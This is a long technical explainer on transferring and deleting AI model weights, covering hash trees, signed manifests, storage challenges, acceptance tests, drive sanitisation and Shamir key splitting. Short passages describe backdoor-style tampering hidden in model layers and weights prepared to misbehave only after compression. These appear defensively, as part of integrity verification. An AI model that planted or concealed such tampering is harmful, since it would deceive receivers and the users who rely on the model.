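The parties can cut the model's files into chunks and hash each chunk separately, so that the receiver has to fetch only the damaged chunks again. With a single hash for the whole model, a mismatch wouldn't show where the damage is, and the receiver would have to fetch everything again. Separate hashes also let several processors share the work, which a single SHA-256 hash doesn't allow because SHA-256 works through its input in order. At 20 megabytes per chunk, the 2.1 terabytes of Mistral Large 4 make 105,000 chunks, and their hashes take up only 3.4 megabytes.

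A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, reduces this list to a single value:

1. Hash every chunk.
2. Join the hashes in pairs and hash each pair.
3. Repeat until only one hash, the root, is left. With 105,000 chunks, this takes 17 rounds.

Changing one bit of the model changes the hash of its chunk and every hash above it, including the root. If the sender's and receiver's roots differ, they compare the two hashes just below the root, continue down from one that doesn't match, and reach a damaged chunk after 17 steps. The sender then resends that 20-megabyte chunk, which takes 16 milliseconds over the 10-gigabit link in the earlier example, instead of 28 minutes for the whole model.

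The receiver can also check each chunk as it arrives, using only the trusted root and the 17 neighbouring hashes (544 bytes) along the path from the chunk to the root. An interrupted transfer can therefore resume where it stopped, and the receiver detects false data at the first bad chunk.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) also uses a hash tree for large models, but with one hash per layer (one stage of the model's calculations). Its sample record describes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters in 96 layers. At two bytes per parameter, a layer would average 37.5 gigabytes, and the sender would have to resend the whole layer if one bit were wrong. Hashes per layer are useful for comparing two versions of a model, but small chunks of equal size suit a transfer better.

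### Who sent the files?

An attacker who replaces both the files and the list of hashes can make the two match. The sender therefore signs the list with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature with the corresponding public key, which it should have obtained beforehand through a channel it trusts.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has published a format for signing models. According to *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025), the signer makes a manifest, which lists every file in a package with its hash, and signs the whole manifest. The package can include the configuration and the tokenizer as well as the weights. The signature is stored in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model. The verification software first checks the signature, then recomputes the files' hashes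 and compares them with the signed ones, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*.

A signed manifest would expose a missing tokenizer, which a check of the large weight files alone would not. But it has only one hash per file, so a mismatch in a 15-gigabyte file would mean resending the whole file. The parties could add the list of chunk hashes to the package as another file, which the signature would also cover.

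The OpenSSF format works with a company's existing certificates, with bare keys or with Sigstore, a service that can tie a signature to somebody's login instead of a long-lived key. The public Sigstore service records signatures in a public log, so companies that want to keep a handover secret would do better with a private installation or with keys they exchange in person. Nvidia already uses the format for every model it publishes in its own catalogue, and the same steps work for a private handover.

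A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe to open. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) warns that some common formats, including Python's pickle files and TensorFlow's SavedModel, can contain code that may run on the user's machine. Google recommends Safetensors for weights alone and GGUF for weights with some accompanying information, because neither is meant to carry executable code. The format matters in a handover because the receiver has to load the files on a machine that also holds the decrypted model. If the model also needs custom inference code, the receiver's engineers have to review that code whatever format the weights are in.

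### Does the receiver still have them?

If the sender asks the receiver for the root hash, a correct answer proves nothing about what the receiver has stored, because the sender supplied that hash along with the files. A badly written script could copy the hash from the manifest into the receipt while half the model was missing.

Most false confirmations would presumably be honest mistakes like this one, but storage companies can have reasons to lie. In *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007) set out to let customers check that an untrusted company still has their data without downloading it. In a longer version, *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, they note that such a company may hide a loss to protect its reputation, or delete rarely used data to resell the space. A receiver that wants to run the model has little reason to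 do either, but one paid only to preserve it might.

The sender needs to ask a question whose answer the receiver could not have prepared. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, begin with a simple method, which would work like this in a handover:

1. The sender picks a new random key and mixes it into a hash of all the files, using its own copy.
2. It sends the receiver the key, but not the result.
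3. The receiver computes the same keyed hash from its stored files and returns it.
4. The sender compares the two results.

The key should go into the calculation before the files. If the key came only at the end, a receiver using SHA-256 could read the files once, save the state of the calculation, discard the files, and still answer every later question correctly.

Juels and Kaliski object that the company storing the data has to read the whole file for every check, which is a burden if it has many customers who check often. A handover needs only one check. At 2 gigabytes per second, reading 2.1 terabytes takes about 17 minutes, and the check covers every bit. The simple method therefore seems better for a handover than methods that read less of the file.

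Before the sender deletes its copy, it can also prepare several keys with their answers, each of which can be used for one later check. Anthropic, which has promised to preserve its released models, could use such keys to check a model that another organisation stored on its behalf.

### Checking a random sample

For frequent checks, the sender can ask about a random sample of chunks. Let *f* be the share of chunks that are missing or damaged and *s* the number of random checks. Each check has a chance of 1 − *f* of landing on a good chunk, so all of them miss the damage with probability (1 − *f*)^*s*. The chance of finding it is:

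1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

If 1% of the chunks are missing, the sender needs 0.99^*s* to be at most 0.01:

- *s* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.99) = 458.2
- so 459 checks find a gap with 99% probability

Ateniese and colleagues give 460 for the same case. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chunks missing, not on the size of the model. If 10% of the chunks were missing, 44 checks would be enough, while 0.1% would take 4,603. If one of 140 equal files were missing, 459 checks would reveal it about 96% of the time.

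The sender can compute the right answers from its own copy while it still has one. For checks after deletion, Ateniese and colleagues have the owner calculate a small tag for each block before delivery and store the tags with the data. The storage company combines the requested blocks and their tags into one short proof, which the owner checks with a secret key. In their example of a 4-gigabyte file, the challenge is 168 bytes and the answer is 148 bytes. Each challenge uses a new random key, so the company can't predict which blocks it will need. They also suggest that the owner run a challenge before deleting its local copy, and a sender moving weights needs the same check.

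Sampling is poor at finding small gaps. If only one of the 105,000 chunks is missing, 459 checks have about a 1 in 230 chance of finding the gap, even though that chunk holds 10 million parameters. Ateniese and colleagues point out that even a single changed bit may destroy an encrypted file.

An error-correcting code closes this gap by adding spare data, from which the owner can rebuild small missing parts. Juels and Kaliski combine one with hidden check values called sentinels. The owner encrypts the file and scatters the sentinels through it, where they look like any other data, and later asks the storage company for the values at some of their positions. If the company has damaged 20% of the file, each sentinel has about a one in five chance of revealing it, so checking a few hundred is more than enough to detect the damage. The sentinels will probably miss damage to only three bits,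 but the code can repair it. The spare data and sentinels might add 15% to the file, increasing 2.1 terabytes to about 2.4.

None of these methods shows where the data is. If the receiver can still read the sender's storage, perhaps because both rent space from the same cloud company, its software could answer every challenge from the copy that the sender is about to delete. The sender should cut off that access before it sends the challenge. A successful answer also doesn't show that the receiver can decrypt the files. And as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge, a company can pass the test and then refuse to give the data back.

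### The same weights on different hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many companies run them for customers. After users complained about uneven quality, it built a test of how well each host's version makes tool calls, the structured requests by which a model uses another program. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host the same 4,000 requests. It then measures how closely the host's version agrees with Moonshot's own service on when to call a tool, and what share of the calls have the required format. These are some of the results for the K2 0905 model on 15 November 2025:

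| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls made | Calls in the right format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it has an interest in the outcome, though it published half of the test requests and the code for running them. The table doesn't show why a host did badly. Some may have used a compressed version of the weights or outdated software.

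An engineer writing on the blog of vLLM, the open-source inference program, found more direct evidence that software alone can do this. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the engineer describes running K2 0905 on vLLM and getting only 218 valid tool calls, against 1,286 on Moonshot's service. There were three causes:

- vLLM dropped a setting that marks where the model's reply should begin, so the model often carried on the user's text instead of answering.
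- vLLM converted empty messages into a different data structure, which then appeared in the prompt as stray text.
- The code that reads tool calls rejected any whose label differed slightly from the expected form.

Moonshot fixed the first two by changing the small files that control how prompts are laid out. Valid calls rose to 1,007 out of 1,325 attempts. Most of the remaining failures seem to have come from the absence of a program that Moonshot runs on its own servers to stop the model from calling tools that the user hasn't offered. That program isn't part of the weights, so a sender that wants the receiver to match its public service would have to hand over such additions too.

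### Faults on the developer's own servers

Even the organisation that trained a model can serve it badly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The company attributed the problems solely to its infrastructure.

In one case, Anthropic's system sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. In another, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

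The remaining fault was in the step that chooses the next token. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so they could rank different tokens as most likely, and the best token was sometimes dropped. When engineers fixed this, they removed an older workaround that had been hiding a different bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain models and numbers of simultaneous requests, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

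Anthropic's usual tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A new receiver would probably find such faults even harder to spot because it has less experience of the model's normal behaviour.

The sampling formula gives a rough number of test requests a receiver needs. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a receiver who sends 100 has about a 55% chance of seeing it at least once, and needs to send 574 to reach 99%. This calculation assumes that each request is equally likely to be affected. Anthropic's system tended to send follow-up requests to the same server, so a tester who stayed in one conversation could have missed the fault. The calculation also assumes that the tester would recognise a slightly worse answer.

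### Designing an acceptance test

An acceptance test compares the model on the receiver's machines with the model on the sender's. Testers can't require the two to produce identical text, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and chips that add them in a different order may get results that differ in the last digits. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 50.1% and "no" 49.9%, a difference that small can make "no" the more likely word, and the two answers then differ from that word on.

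Moonshot's results show how much scores can vary when the settings also allow random choices. In repeated runs on K2 0905, its own service averaged 84% on the measure of agreement, with a lowest score of 82.71%, so Moonshot accepted anything above 80%. For K2 Thinking, the average was 76% and the limit 73%. Moonshot's own service would have failed a test that required perfect agreement. But a generous limit also lets small faults through, because a host that had dropped from 84% to 81% would pass.

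A more sensitive method is to give both copies the same fixed text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token at each point. Because the text is fixed, a different choice at one point doesn't affect later comparisons. The sender can do this in a private handover because both sides can record the model's internal results.

A workable test, again assembled for illustration, might go like this:

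1. The sender loads the exact package it will deliver and runs a fixed set of prompts, with the random choices turned off where possible. It records the answers and probabilities.
2. It repeats the run several times, if possible on the type of chips the receiver uses, to measure the normal variation.
3. Both sides agree on limits before the receiver has seen any of its own results.
4. The receiver runs the prompts on the machines it will really use, many at a time and in separate sessions.
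5. Both sides examine anything outside the limits while the sender still has its copy.

The sender should produce its reference answers by running the package, not its public service, because the service may depend on programs that the sender isn't delivering. The receiver's machines should have no connection to that service during the test, or a misconfigured program could fetch the right answers from it.

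The prompts should cover long answers, tool calls and, if the model accepts them, images. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of tests, which the company built after tracing many poor scores to wrong settings for how the model picks tokens. The suite checks those settings first. It also includes a five-minute image test, which can expose a broken installation, and mathematics problems with long answers, which can reveal memory faults and compression damage that short tests miss. The full set took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. A similar test would lengthen the overlap period by most of a day, which seems acceptable for a model that nobody could replace.

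### Flaws older than the signature

If someone tampered with the model before the sender signed it, the receiver's hashes will still match, because both sides have the same flawed files, and the signature will still be valid. Google acknowledges that signatures can't guarantee a developer's good intentions. The sender's reference answers won't reveal the tampering either if they came from the flawed model.

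Ordinary tests may also miss deliberate tampering. *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for tracing digital content, describes attacks that hide a malicious addition in unimportant layers without changing the model's accuracy much. A signature helps detect such tampering only if it happened after the model was signed.

| What went wrong | Signed hashes | Storage challenge | Acceptance test |
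|---|---|---|---|
| Damage on the way | Find it | Finds it if the check covers that part | May miss it |
| An outsider swaps the files and the hash list | Find it | Finds it if the sender checks against its own copy | May miss it |
| The receiver loses files after its first check | Miss it | Finds it if the check covers that part | Finds it only if run again from those files |
| Wrong settings or software | Miss it unless the fault is in a delivered file | Misses it | Probably finds it |
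| Tampering before signing | Miss it | Misses it | Probably misses it |

To guard against a sender that delivers a weaker model than it promised, the receiver can choose some prompts of its own after delivery, run them on both its copy and the sender's live service, and compare the results. This works only while the sender still runs the model, and it wouldn't expose a flaw that the live service shares.

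Sharif proposes a chain of signed records covering, in order, the training data, the weights, any compressed version, the installed model and each answer. Each record contains the hash of the one before. The record for a compressed model also lists how far each layer differs from the original. This could be useful because an attacker can prepare weights that behave well until somebody compresses them. Sharif cites research in which such attacks succeeded 88.7% of the time. A receiver that compresses its copy should therefore repeat the acceptance test on the compressed version.

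The chain makes it harder to change a record unnoticed, but it can't show that the original record was true. A developer could barely look for poisoned data and still sign a statement that it found none. Sharif's proposal also leaves out tests of the model's behaviour. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Individual drafts have no official standing, and this version expired on 2 October 2026.

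### The confirmation before deletion

A message that the transfer is "complete" is too vague to justify deleting the sender's copy. It might refer only to the download. A useful confirmation would contain:

- the names of both organisations, a unique number for the transfer, and the date and time
- the hash of the signed manifest, so that nobody can confuse this version with another
- a statement that the receiver recomputed every hash from the files in their final place of storage, after they left the transfer machine
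- the sender's fresh challenge and the receiver's answer
- confirmation that the receiver decrypted the files with its own keys and has a tested backup of those keys
- the chips, software versions and settings on which the model ran
- the acceptance limits, the full results and any failure that the parties have decided to tolerate
- confirmation that the model ran without any connection to the sender's storage, key servers or licence servers
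- an explicit statement that the sender may now delete its copy

Two people authorised to waive the receiver's right to another delivery should sign the whole document. If the receiver's chips can produce a signed statement of which model they have loaded, the receiver can attach that too.

Before deleting its copy, the sender should check the signatures, compare the challenge answer with its own calculation and go through the test results, rather than rely on a report that the checks passed. A lost confirmation only delays the deletion. The receiver should also restart the model from its stored files before signing, because a model can keep running from a machine's memory after the files on disk have gone. The loss would then appear only at the next restart, when the sender might have no copy left to send.

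## How can the sender show that it has kept no copy?

The sender can't prove that it has kept no copy. It can show that a particular drive no longer holds the weights, but no test of that drive rules out a copy on another one. The receiver can still get good evidence that an honest sender hasn't overlooked a copy. If the sender wants to cheat, the receiver has to rely mostly on penalties and on employees who might report it.

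### Why absence is harder to prove than possession

Answering the receiver's questions cannot show that the sender has kept no copy, because a company with a hidden copy can give the same answers as a company without one. The receiver, by contrast, can show that it has the weights just by answering a question that nobody could answer without them.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, use the example of a locked safe. A borrower who returns the safe without ever having had the key has given up any chance of reading what is inside. Returning an encrypted file proves nothing, because the borrower may have kept an identical copy. As *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) points out, a deletion certificate for ordinary data therefore shows at most that somebody deleted one copy.

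Arms inspectors have a similar problem when they check that a country is hiding nothing. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes three ways of coping with it: inspectors start from what the country has declared, look separately for omissions, and keep count of a limited resource that the forbidden activity needs. For AI, that resource would be computer chips, and the more of them inspectors can account for, the fewer remain for secret work.

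Counting disk space wouldn't work nearly as well, because the full 2.1 terabytes of Mistral Large 4 fit on one ordinary drive, and the 298-gigabyte version fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

### Where copies persist

Most senders are presumably honest but have more copies than they can track. Training alone creates many copies across many chips, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI. Running the model for customers creates more.

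An obvious way to find them is to search every disk for files with the same hashes as the originals, but this misses a lot:

| Where a copy may persist | Why people overlook it | Would a search for the original hashes find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | They run automatically and may keep deleted files for months | Often not, because backup software packs files into archives |
| Training checkpoints (snapshots saved during training) | Researchers save many of them | Usually not, because the numbers differ |
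| Inference servers | A service may run the model on hundreds of machines | On disk, if the files are unchanged, but not in memory |
| Download caches | Programs create them without asking | Yes, if the files are complete |
| Compressed versions | Engineers make them for tests | No |
| Fine-tuned descendants (versions trained further for some task) | They have other names and belong to other teams | No |
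| Cloud companies and partners | The sender can't search their storage | Only if they run the search |

Engineers often store a fine-tuned version as a small file of changes, which is no use without the original model. But if they merge the changes into the original weights, the result is a complete model. A sender that kept both the merged model and the file of changes could subtract the changes from the merged model and recover the original, apart from rounding errors.

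It is harder to decide whether a model trained on the original's answers counts as a copy. It may be smaller and share none of the original's weights, and it still works after the sender deletes every copy of the original. A sender that has saved millions of the original's answers could also train such a model after the move. The parties therefore have to agree on whether the sender may keep these models and the saved answers.

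*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on privacy tests for AI models, counts sharing weights with a known partner as a release that nobody can withdraw. A developer whose model runs on a service like Amazon's Bedrock can only ask the cloud company to delete the model.

### Auditing the list of copies

An auditor can compare the sender's list of copies with its storage records, backup schedules and logs of large transfers, and can ask engineers where they kept their test versions. This is much easier if the sender has followed RAND's advice to keep all copies on a few monitored systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a stricter approach of confining the weights to a few physical locations during both training and use, with security that another party can check. A company would have to start this before training, because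 it can't reconstruct years later where every file went.

Two teams searching separately can estimate how many copies they have both missed. Suppose the first team finds 40 copies, the second finds 36, and 32 are on both lists.

- The second team found 32 of the first team's 40 copies, or 80%.
- If it also found 80% of all the copies, there are 36 ÷ 0.8 = 45 in total.
- Together, the teams found 40 + 36 − 32 = 44, so about one copy is still missing.

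Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way. The method assumes the searches are independent and every copy is equally easy to find. The second assumption fails if a copy is in an encrypted archive that neither team can open, or if somebody has hidden one on purpose.

Logs have limits too. *The Closing Window* warns that even with tamper-proof records of training, someone might extract the weights through a side channel, for instance by measuring a chip's power use. The developer would find this much easier than an outsider, because the chips are in its own building.

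### Wiping and destroying drives

Once the sender has a list, it has to make each device on it unreadable. The main American guidance on this is NIST's SP 800-88, which the agency revised in September 2025 for the first time since 2014, as *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). Cyber Compliance Watch summarises its three methods:

- Clear: overwrite the storage that users can reach, which protects against casual recovery.
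- Purge: use a stronger technique, such as the drive's own block erase, to defeat recovery in a laboratory.
- Destroy: shred or burn the drive.

Clearing is a poor choice for weights on solid-state drives. These drives spread data out to even out wear, so an overwrite may go to a new place and leave the old data in an area that users can't reach. Purging should also erase that area, but it relies on the manufacturer having implemented the erase command correctly. NIST says the revision addresses how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation of both methods.

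NIST defines sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so the sender first has to decide whose attempts to recover the data it wants to guard against. The summary describes a stronger goal, making access infeasible regardless of the effort applied.

The receiver can also send a witness to watch the sender destroy the drives. The witness should check each drive's serial number against the list and confirm that the drive holds the weights, because otherwise the sender could shred an empty one. This is strong evidence about those drives, but it doesn't show whether other drives hold copies. A signed certificate is weaker evidence. It usually just records the serial numbers, the method, the date and the people responsible, and it is useful mainly because a named person has signed it.

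### Destroying the key instead

If the sender has only ever stored the weights encrypted, it can make every stored copy unreadable at once by destroying every copy of the key. This method, called cryptographic erasure, also works on forgotten backups and on files at a cloud company, without anyone having to find them first.

Destroying the encryption key fails if anybody saved the weights unencrypted, even once during a test. It also fails if one copy of the key survives, and a key is much easier to hide than a model. A typical key is 32 bytes, so an employee could write it on paper as 64 characters. The sender probably made backup copies of the key too.

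The evidence is better if a hardware security module, a device built to keep keys from leaving it, created the key and never exported it. The auditor can then watch the sender erase the module. The next section covers another option, splitting the key among several parties.

The handover creates one more key, which protects the weights during delivery. The sender has to destroy that key and the encrypted package, including any spare copies it kept in case the first delivery failed. The receiver should encrypt its copy with keys that the sender has never held.

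### Filling the memory with random data

An auditor who doesn't trust the sender's software can test a device by filling it up. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, described a way of doing this for small devices such as wireless sensors:

1. The auditor sends the device enough random data to fill its entire memory.
2. The device writes the data over everything it holds.
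3. The device sends the data back, and the auditor checks it.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns all of it has no room for anything else. But sending everything back is slow. An ordinary hash would be shorter, but a cheating device could compute it as the data arrived, without storing the data. Perito and Tsudik ask for a keyed hash whose key is the last part of the random data. The device needs the key to begin the calculation, so it has to store the rest of the data until the key arrives.

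On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds and the fastest keyed hash took 28 seconds. For a device that holds 2.1 terabytes, the test would take about 45 minutes. Sending the random data over the 10-gigabit link in the earlier examples would take 28 minutes, and reading it back for the keyed hash would take 17 minutes.

As with a storage challenge, the auditor could save time by checking only a random sample of blocks. Perito and Tsudik say that 512 checks have a 99.94% chance of catching a device that has failed to store 1% of its blocks, but their formula gives about 99.4%.

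The test takes only forty-five minutes for one device, but a large developer has far more storage. Filling 10 petabytes over the same link would take about 93 days. The auditor would also have to keep every device full at the same time, or the sender could move the weights from a device awaiting its test to one that had already passed. The sender would have to store all its other data elsewhere during the test, and it could put a copy of the weights there too.

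The proof also depends on three assumptions that are safer for a sensor than for a data centre. The first is that the auditor knows the device's true capacity. Solid-state drives have spare space that users can't see, often around 7%. On a 30-terabyte drive that is 2.1 terabytes, enough to hold all of Mistral Large 4 if somebody had altered the drive's built-in software to use it. The second is that nobody has modified the hardware. The third is that the device has no outside help, because it could otherwise send the random data to another machine and retrieve it when needed. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming a sensor's radio to prevent this, but in a data centre the auditor would have to unplug every cable except their own.

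Similar tests exist for AI chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly a chip can hash data, which indicates whether the data is in the chip's own memory or somewhere slower. The paper describes these measurements as heuristic indicators rather than proofs. The chips' memory is the easier part to erase anyway, because it loses its contents when the power is off.

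### Why quantum deletion doesn't help

Broadbent and Islam showed that a recipient can prove it has deleted data if the originator encrypts the data into quantum states, which in general can't be copied. Before it has the key, the recipient can measure these states in a way that destroys the data and produces a string of bits. If the originator checks the string and finds it correct, the recipient can't recover the data even after learning the key.

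Certified deletion only works if the recipient never had the data in any other form. The sender of an AI model has had the weights in ordinary memory since training, and may have copied them at any point. *Enhanced Security of Public Key Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2025) describes a related weakness in some quantum schemes, where a dishonest recipient can steal the secret first and still produce a valid certificate. The method might one day be useful after an abandoned delivery, when the receiver has the encrypted weights but has never had the key.

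### Looking for copies nobody declared

Governments would face the same difficulty if they agreed to destroy a dangerous model. *The Closing Window* argues that even a state which had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to others, and calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem".

Research on checking AI agreements is mostly about detecting secret computing rather than kept copies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent methods designed to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

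A stored copy uses no chips, and running one may take as few as four, as with the 610-gigabyte version of Large 4. An inspection that accounted for all but a few dozen of a company's chips would be a great success by the standards of this research, but the few dozen it missed could still run several copies of the model.

Whistleblowers could in principle report a file as easily as a data centre, but fewer people need to know about a file. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 95% if 300 people know (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), but about 2% if only two know. Baker and colleagues say that the value of whistleblower programmes depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

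*The Closing Window* therefore recommends that governments monitor what the developer of a catastrophically dangerous model runs and keep watching for stolen weights, but adds that even this may not be enough. A company that receives a commercial model can do an easier check by sending test prompts to the sender's public services to see whether they still run the transferred model, though this wouldn't detect private use.

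### What the receiver can reasonably claim

The strongest claim a receiver can justify is that the sender deleted the model from an agreed list of systems, that an independent auditor checked this, and that the sender is legally liable if another copy turns up. To support it, the contract should settle:

- which checkpoints, compressed versions, descendants and models trained on the original's answers count as copies
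- which systems are on the list, including those of cloud companies and partners, who should each confirm their own deletions
- how the sender will wipe each system and what evidence it will provide
- when the last backup expires, and the auditor's right to come back after that date
- which executive will sign a statement that, after a proper search, the company knows of no other copy
- what the sender will pay if the statement turns out to be false

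The penalty has to be large, because the receiver will probably never discover a hidden copy. If keeping a copy is worth $10 million to the sender and the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty deters only if it exceeds $10 million ÷ 0.05, or $200 million. A company that is closing down can't credibly promise to pay that much, so the receiver might ask for a guarantee from an insurer or a parent company.

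The parties may also disagree about where a leaked copy came from, since both have held identical files. The receiver can add a watermark to its own copy after the acceptance test. A leaked copy without the mark would suggest that the sender was the source, but would not prove it, because a thief might have removed the mark or the receiver might have kept an unmarked version.

For most commercial models, this is probably enough. An honest sender has good reason to search properly, and a dishonest one would take a large risk for a model that loses value every month. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, no payment would be enough, and even after a clean audit the receiver should plan for the possibility that the sender still has a copy.

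## Can split keys or an escrow holder reduce both risks?

Splitting a key can make both theft and loss less likely. The parties encrypt the weights and divide the key among three holders, any two of whom can rebuild it. This works as long as the holders don't share a weakness, and it protects a stored model better than one in daily use. An escrow agent, a third party that keeps weights or keys and releases them on agreed conditions, can be one of the three holders, which is less risky than giving the agent the whole key.

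### Releasing the key last

Encryption separates the slow delivery of the weights from the handover of access to them. The receiver stores the encrypted files and checks their hashes, and the sender resends anything missing. The sender releases the 32-byte key only after the receiver has a complete, verified copy, and the key arrives in a fraction of a second.

Once the key is released, the sender can't take the weights back. Until then, the sender can call off the handover by keeping the key, and a receiver that refuses to delete the files has only data it can't read.

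This order shortens the overlap period. In the earlier example of Mistral Large 4, sending the files took 28 minutes and reading them back took 17, while a courier might need half a day. If the files are encrypted, only the sender can run the model during that time. But the receiver can't run its acceptance test until it has the key, and Moonshot's tests took about 15 hours. The sender should keep its own copy until the receiver has finished testing. Deleting that copy is a separate, irreversible step.

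The receiver also has to commit before it has seen the model. The sender could reduce this risk by encrypting each of the 105,000 chunks with its own key, calculated from the main key in a way that nobody can reverse. After delivery, the receiver picks 459 chunks at random, and the sender releases only the keys to those chunks. The receiver then compares the decrypted chunks with the signed hashes. If 1% of the package were junk, this check would have a 99% chance of finding some of it. The check would reveal less than half a percent of the model, but it wouldn't show whether the model performs well.

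The key can still be copied or lost. A thief with the encrypted files needs only the 32-byte key to read them. If the receiver loses the key after the sender has deleted everything, the model is gone, as it would be after deliberate cryptographic erasure. Nobody could guess the key, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possibilities.

Encryption makes backups safer, because the receiver can store the encrypted files in several places and they are of little use to a thief without the key. The parties then have to protect a key of a few dozen bytes instead of several terabytes of weights.

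### How a threshold scheme works

Shamir (1979) wrote in *How to Share a Secret* that the most secure arrangement is to keep the key in one well-guarded place, but a computer breakdown, a sudden death or sabotage can then make it permanently inaccessible. Extra copies prevent that but give thieves more chances to steal the key. Encrypting the key doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to protect another key.

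Shamir's threshold scheme splits a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them recover it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing. To let any two of three holders recover a secret, the scheme encodes it in a straight line and gives each holder one point on the line. Two holders can work out the line from their points, but one holder cannot, because many lines pass through a single point.

Suppose the secret is 7. The person who splits it, called the dealer, counts as on a clock with 13 hours, subtracting 13 whenever a result reaches 13 or more. The dealer picks a random slope, say 5, and gives each holder the height of the line at one point:

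- Holder 1: 7 + 5 × 1 = 12
- Holder 2: 7 + 5 × 2 = 17, which becomes 4
- Holder 3: 7 + 5 × 3 = 22, which becomes 9

The dealer then destroys the secret and the slope. If holders 1 and 2 meet, they can find the slope by subtracting holder 1's share from holder 2's, which gives 4 − 12 = −8, or 5 on this clock. They then go back one step from holder 1's share to get the secret, 12 − 5 = 7.

Holder 1 alone learns nothing about the secret. A share of 12 fits a secret of 0 with a slope of 12, a secret of 1 with a slope of 11, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 13 possible secrets. If the scheme used ordinary arithmetic instead of clock arithmetic, holder 3's share would be 22, and holder 3 could narrow the secret to 1, 4, 7 or 10.

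To require three holders, the dealer replaces the line with a curve that takes three points to determine. For a real key, the number of hours on the clock is a prime larger than any possible key, and each share is about as long as the key. The dealer could split the weights the same way, but each share would take up about 2.1 terabytes.

Physical locks can do the same job, but clumsily. Shamir cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

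### Three holders compared

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing its share and a 5% chance of having it stolen. These figures are invented. If any two shares are enough, the parties lose the key when at least two holders lose their shares:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%

The chance of theft is the same, because a thief also needs two shares. The table compares this with other arrangements. In the last two columns, one percentage point of each holder's 5% comes from a cause that affects all three holders at once, such as a bug in software they all use.

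| Who can recover the key | Loss, independent holders | Theft, independent holders | Loss, with a shared cause | Theft, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 0.0125% | 14.3% | 1.01% | 12.5% |
| Any two of three | 0.725% | 0.725% | 1.47% | 1.47% |
| All three together | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 12.5% | 1.01% |

Giving all three holders a full copy makes loss very unlikely but nearly triples the risk of theft, and requiring all three shares does the reverse. Only the two-of-three arrangement reduces both risks compared with a single holder, each by a factor of about seven.

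A weakness shared by the holders removes much of the benefit. It doubles both risks for a two-of-three split and makes losing all three full copies about 80 times more likely. If the holders always failed together, every figure in the table would be 5%.

Shared weaknesses are common in practice. *REACTIVE*, by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, reports that the trustees who hold the keys in electronic elections typically all run identical software and often just press the buttons they are told to press. Corrupted software could show each trustee what they expect to see while leaking their secrets. Three holders of a model's key would have the same problem if they all used the same escrow company's program.

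The figures also assume that nobody replaces a missing share. If one share is lost in a two-of-three arrangement, both of the others become essential, so the holders should replace it quickly. Shamir points out that a new set of shares is easy to issue without changing the key. If the holders destroy the old set, a thief who has one old share can't combine it with a new one. Regular replacement therefore makes it harder for a thief to collect shares over several years.

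### The cryptologists' election

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for people who study encryption, lost the result of its election for three directors and four officers because every key was needed to read it. The association had arranged to use Helios, an electronic voting system, and had appointed an election committee of three (IACR, 2025).

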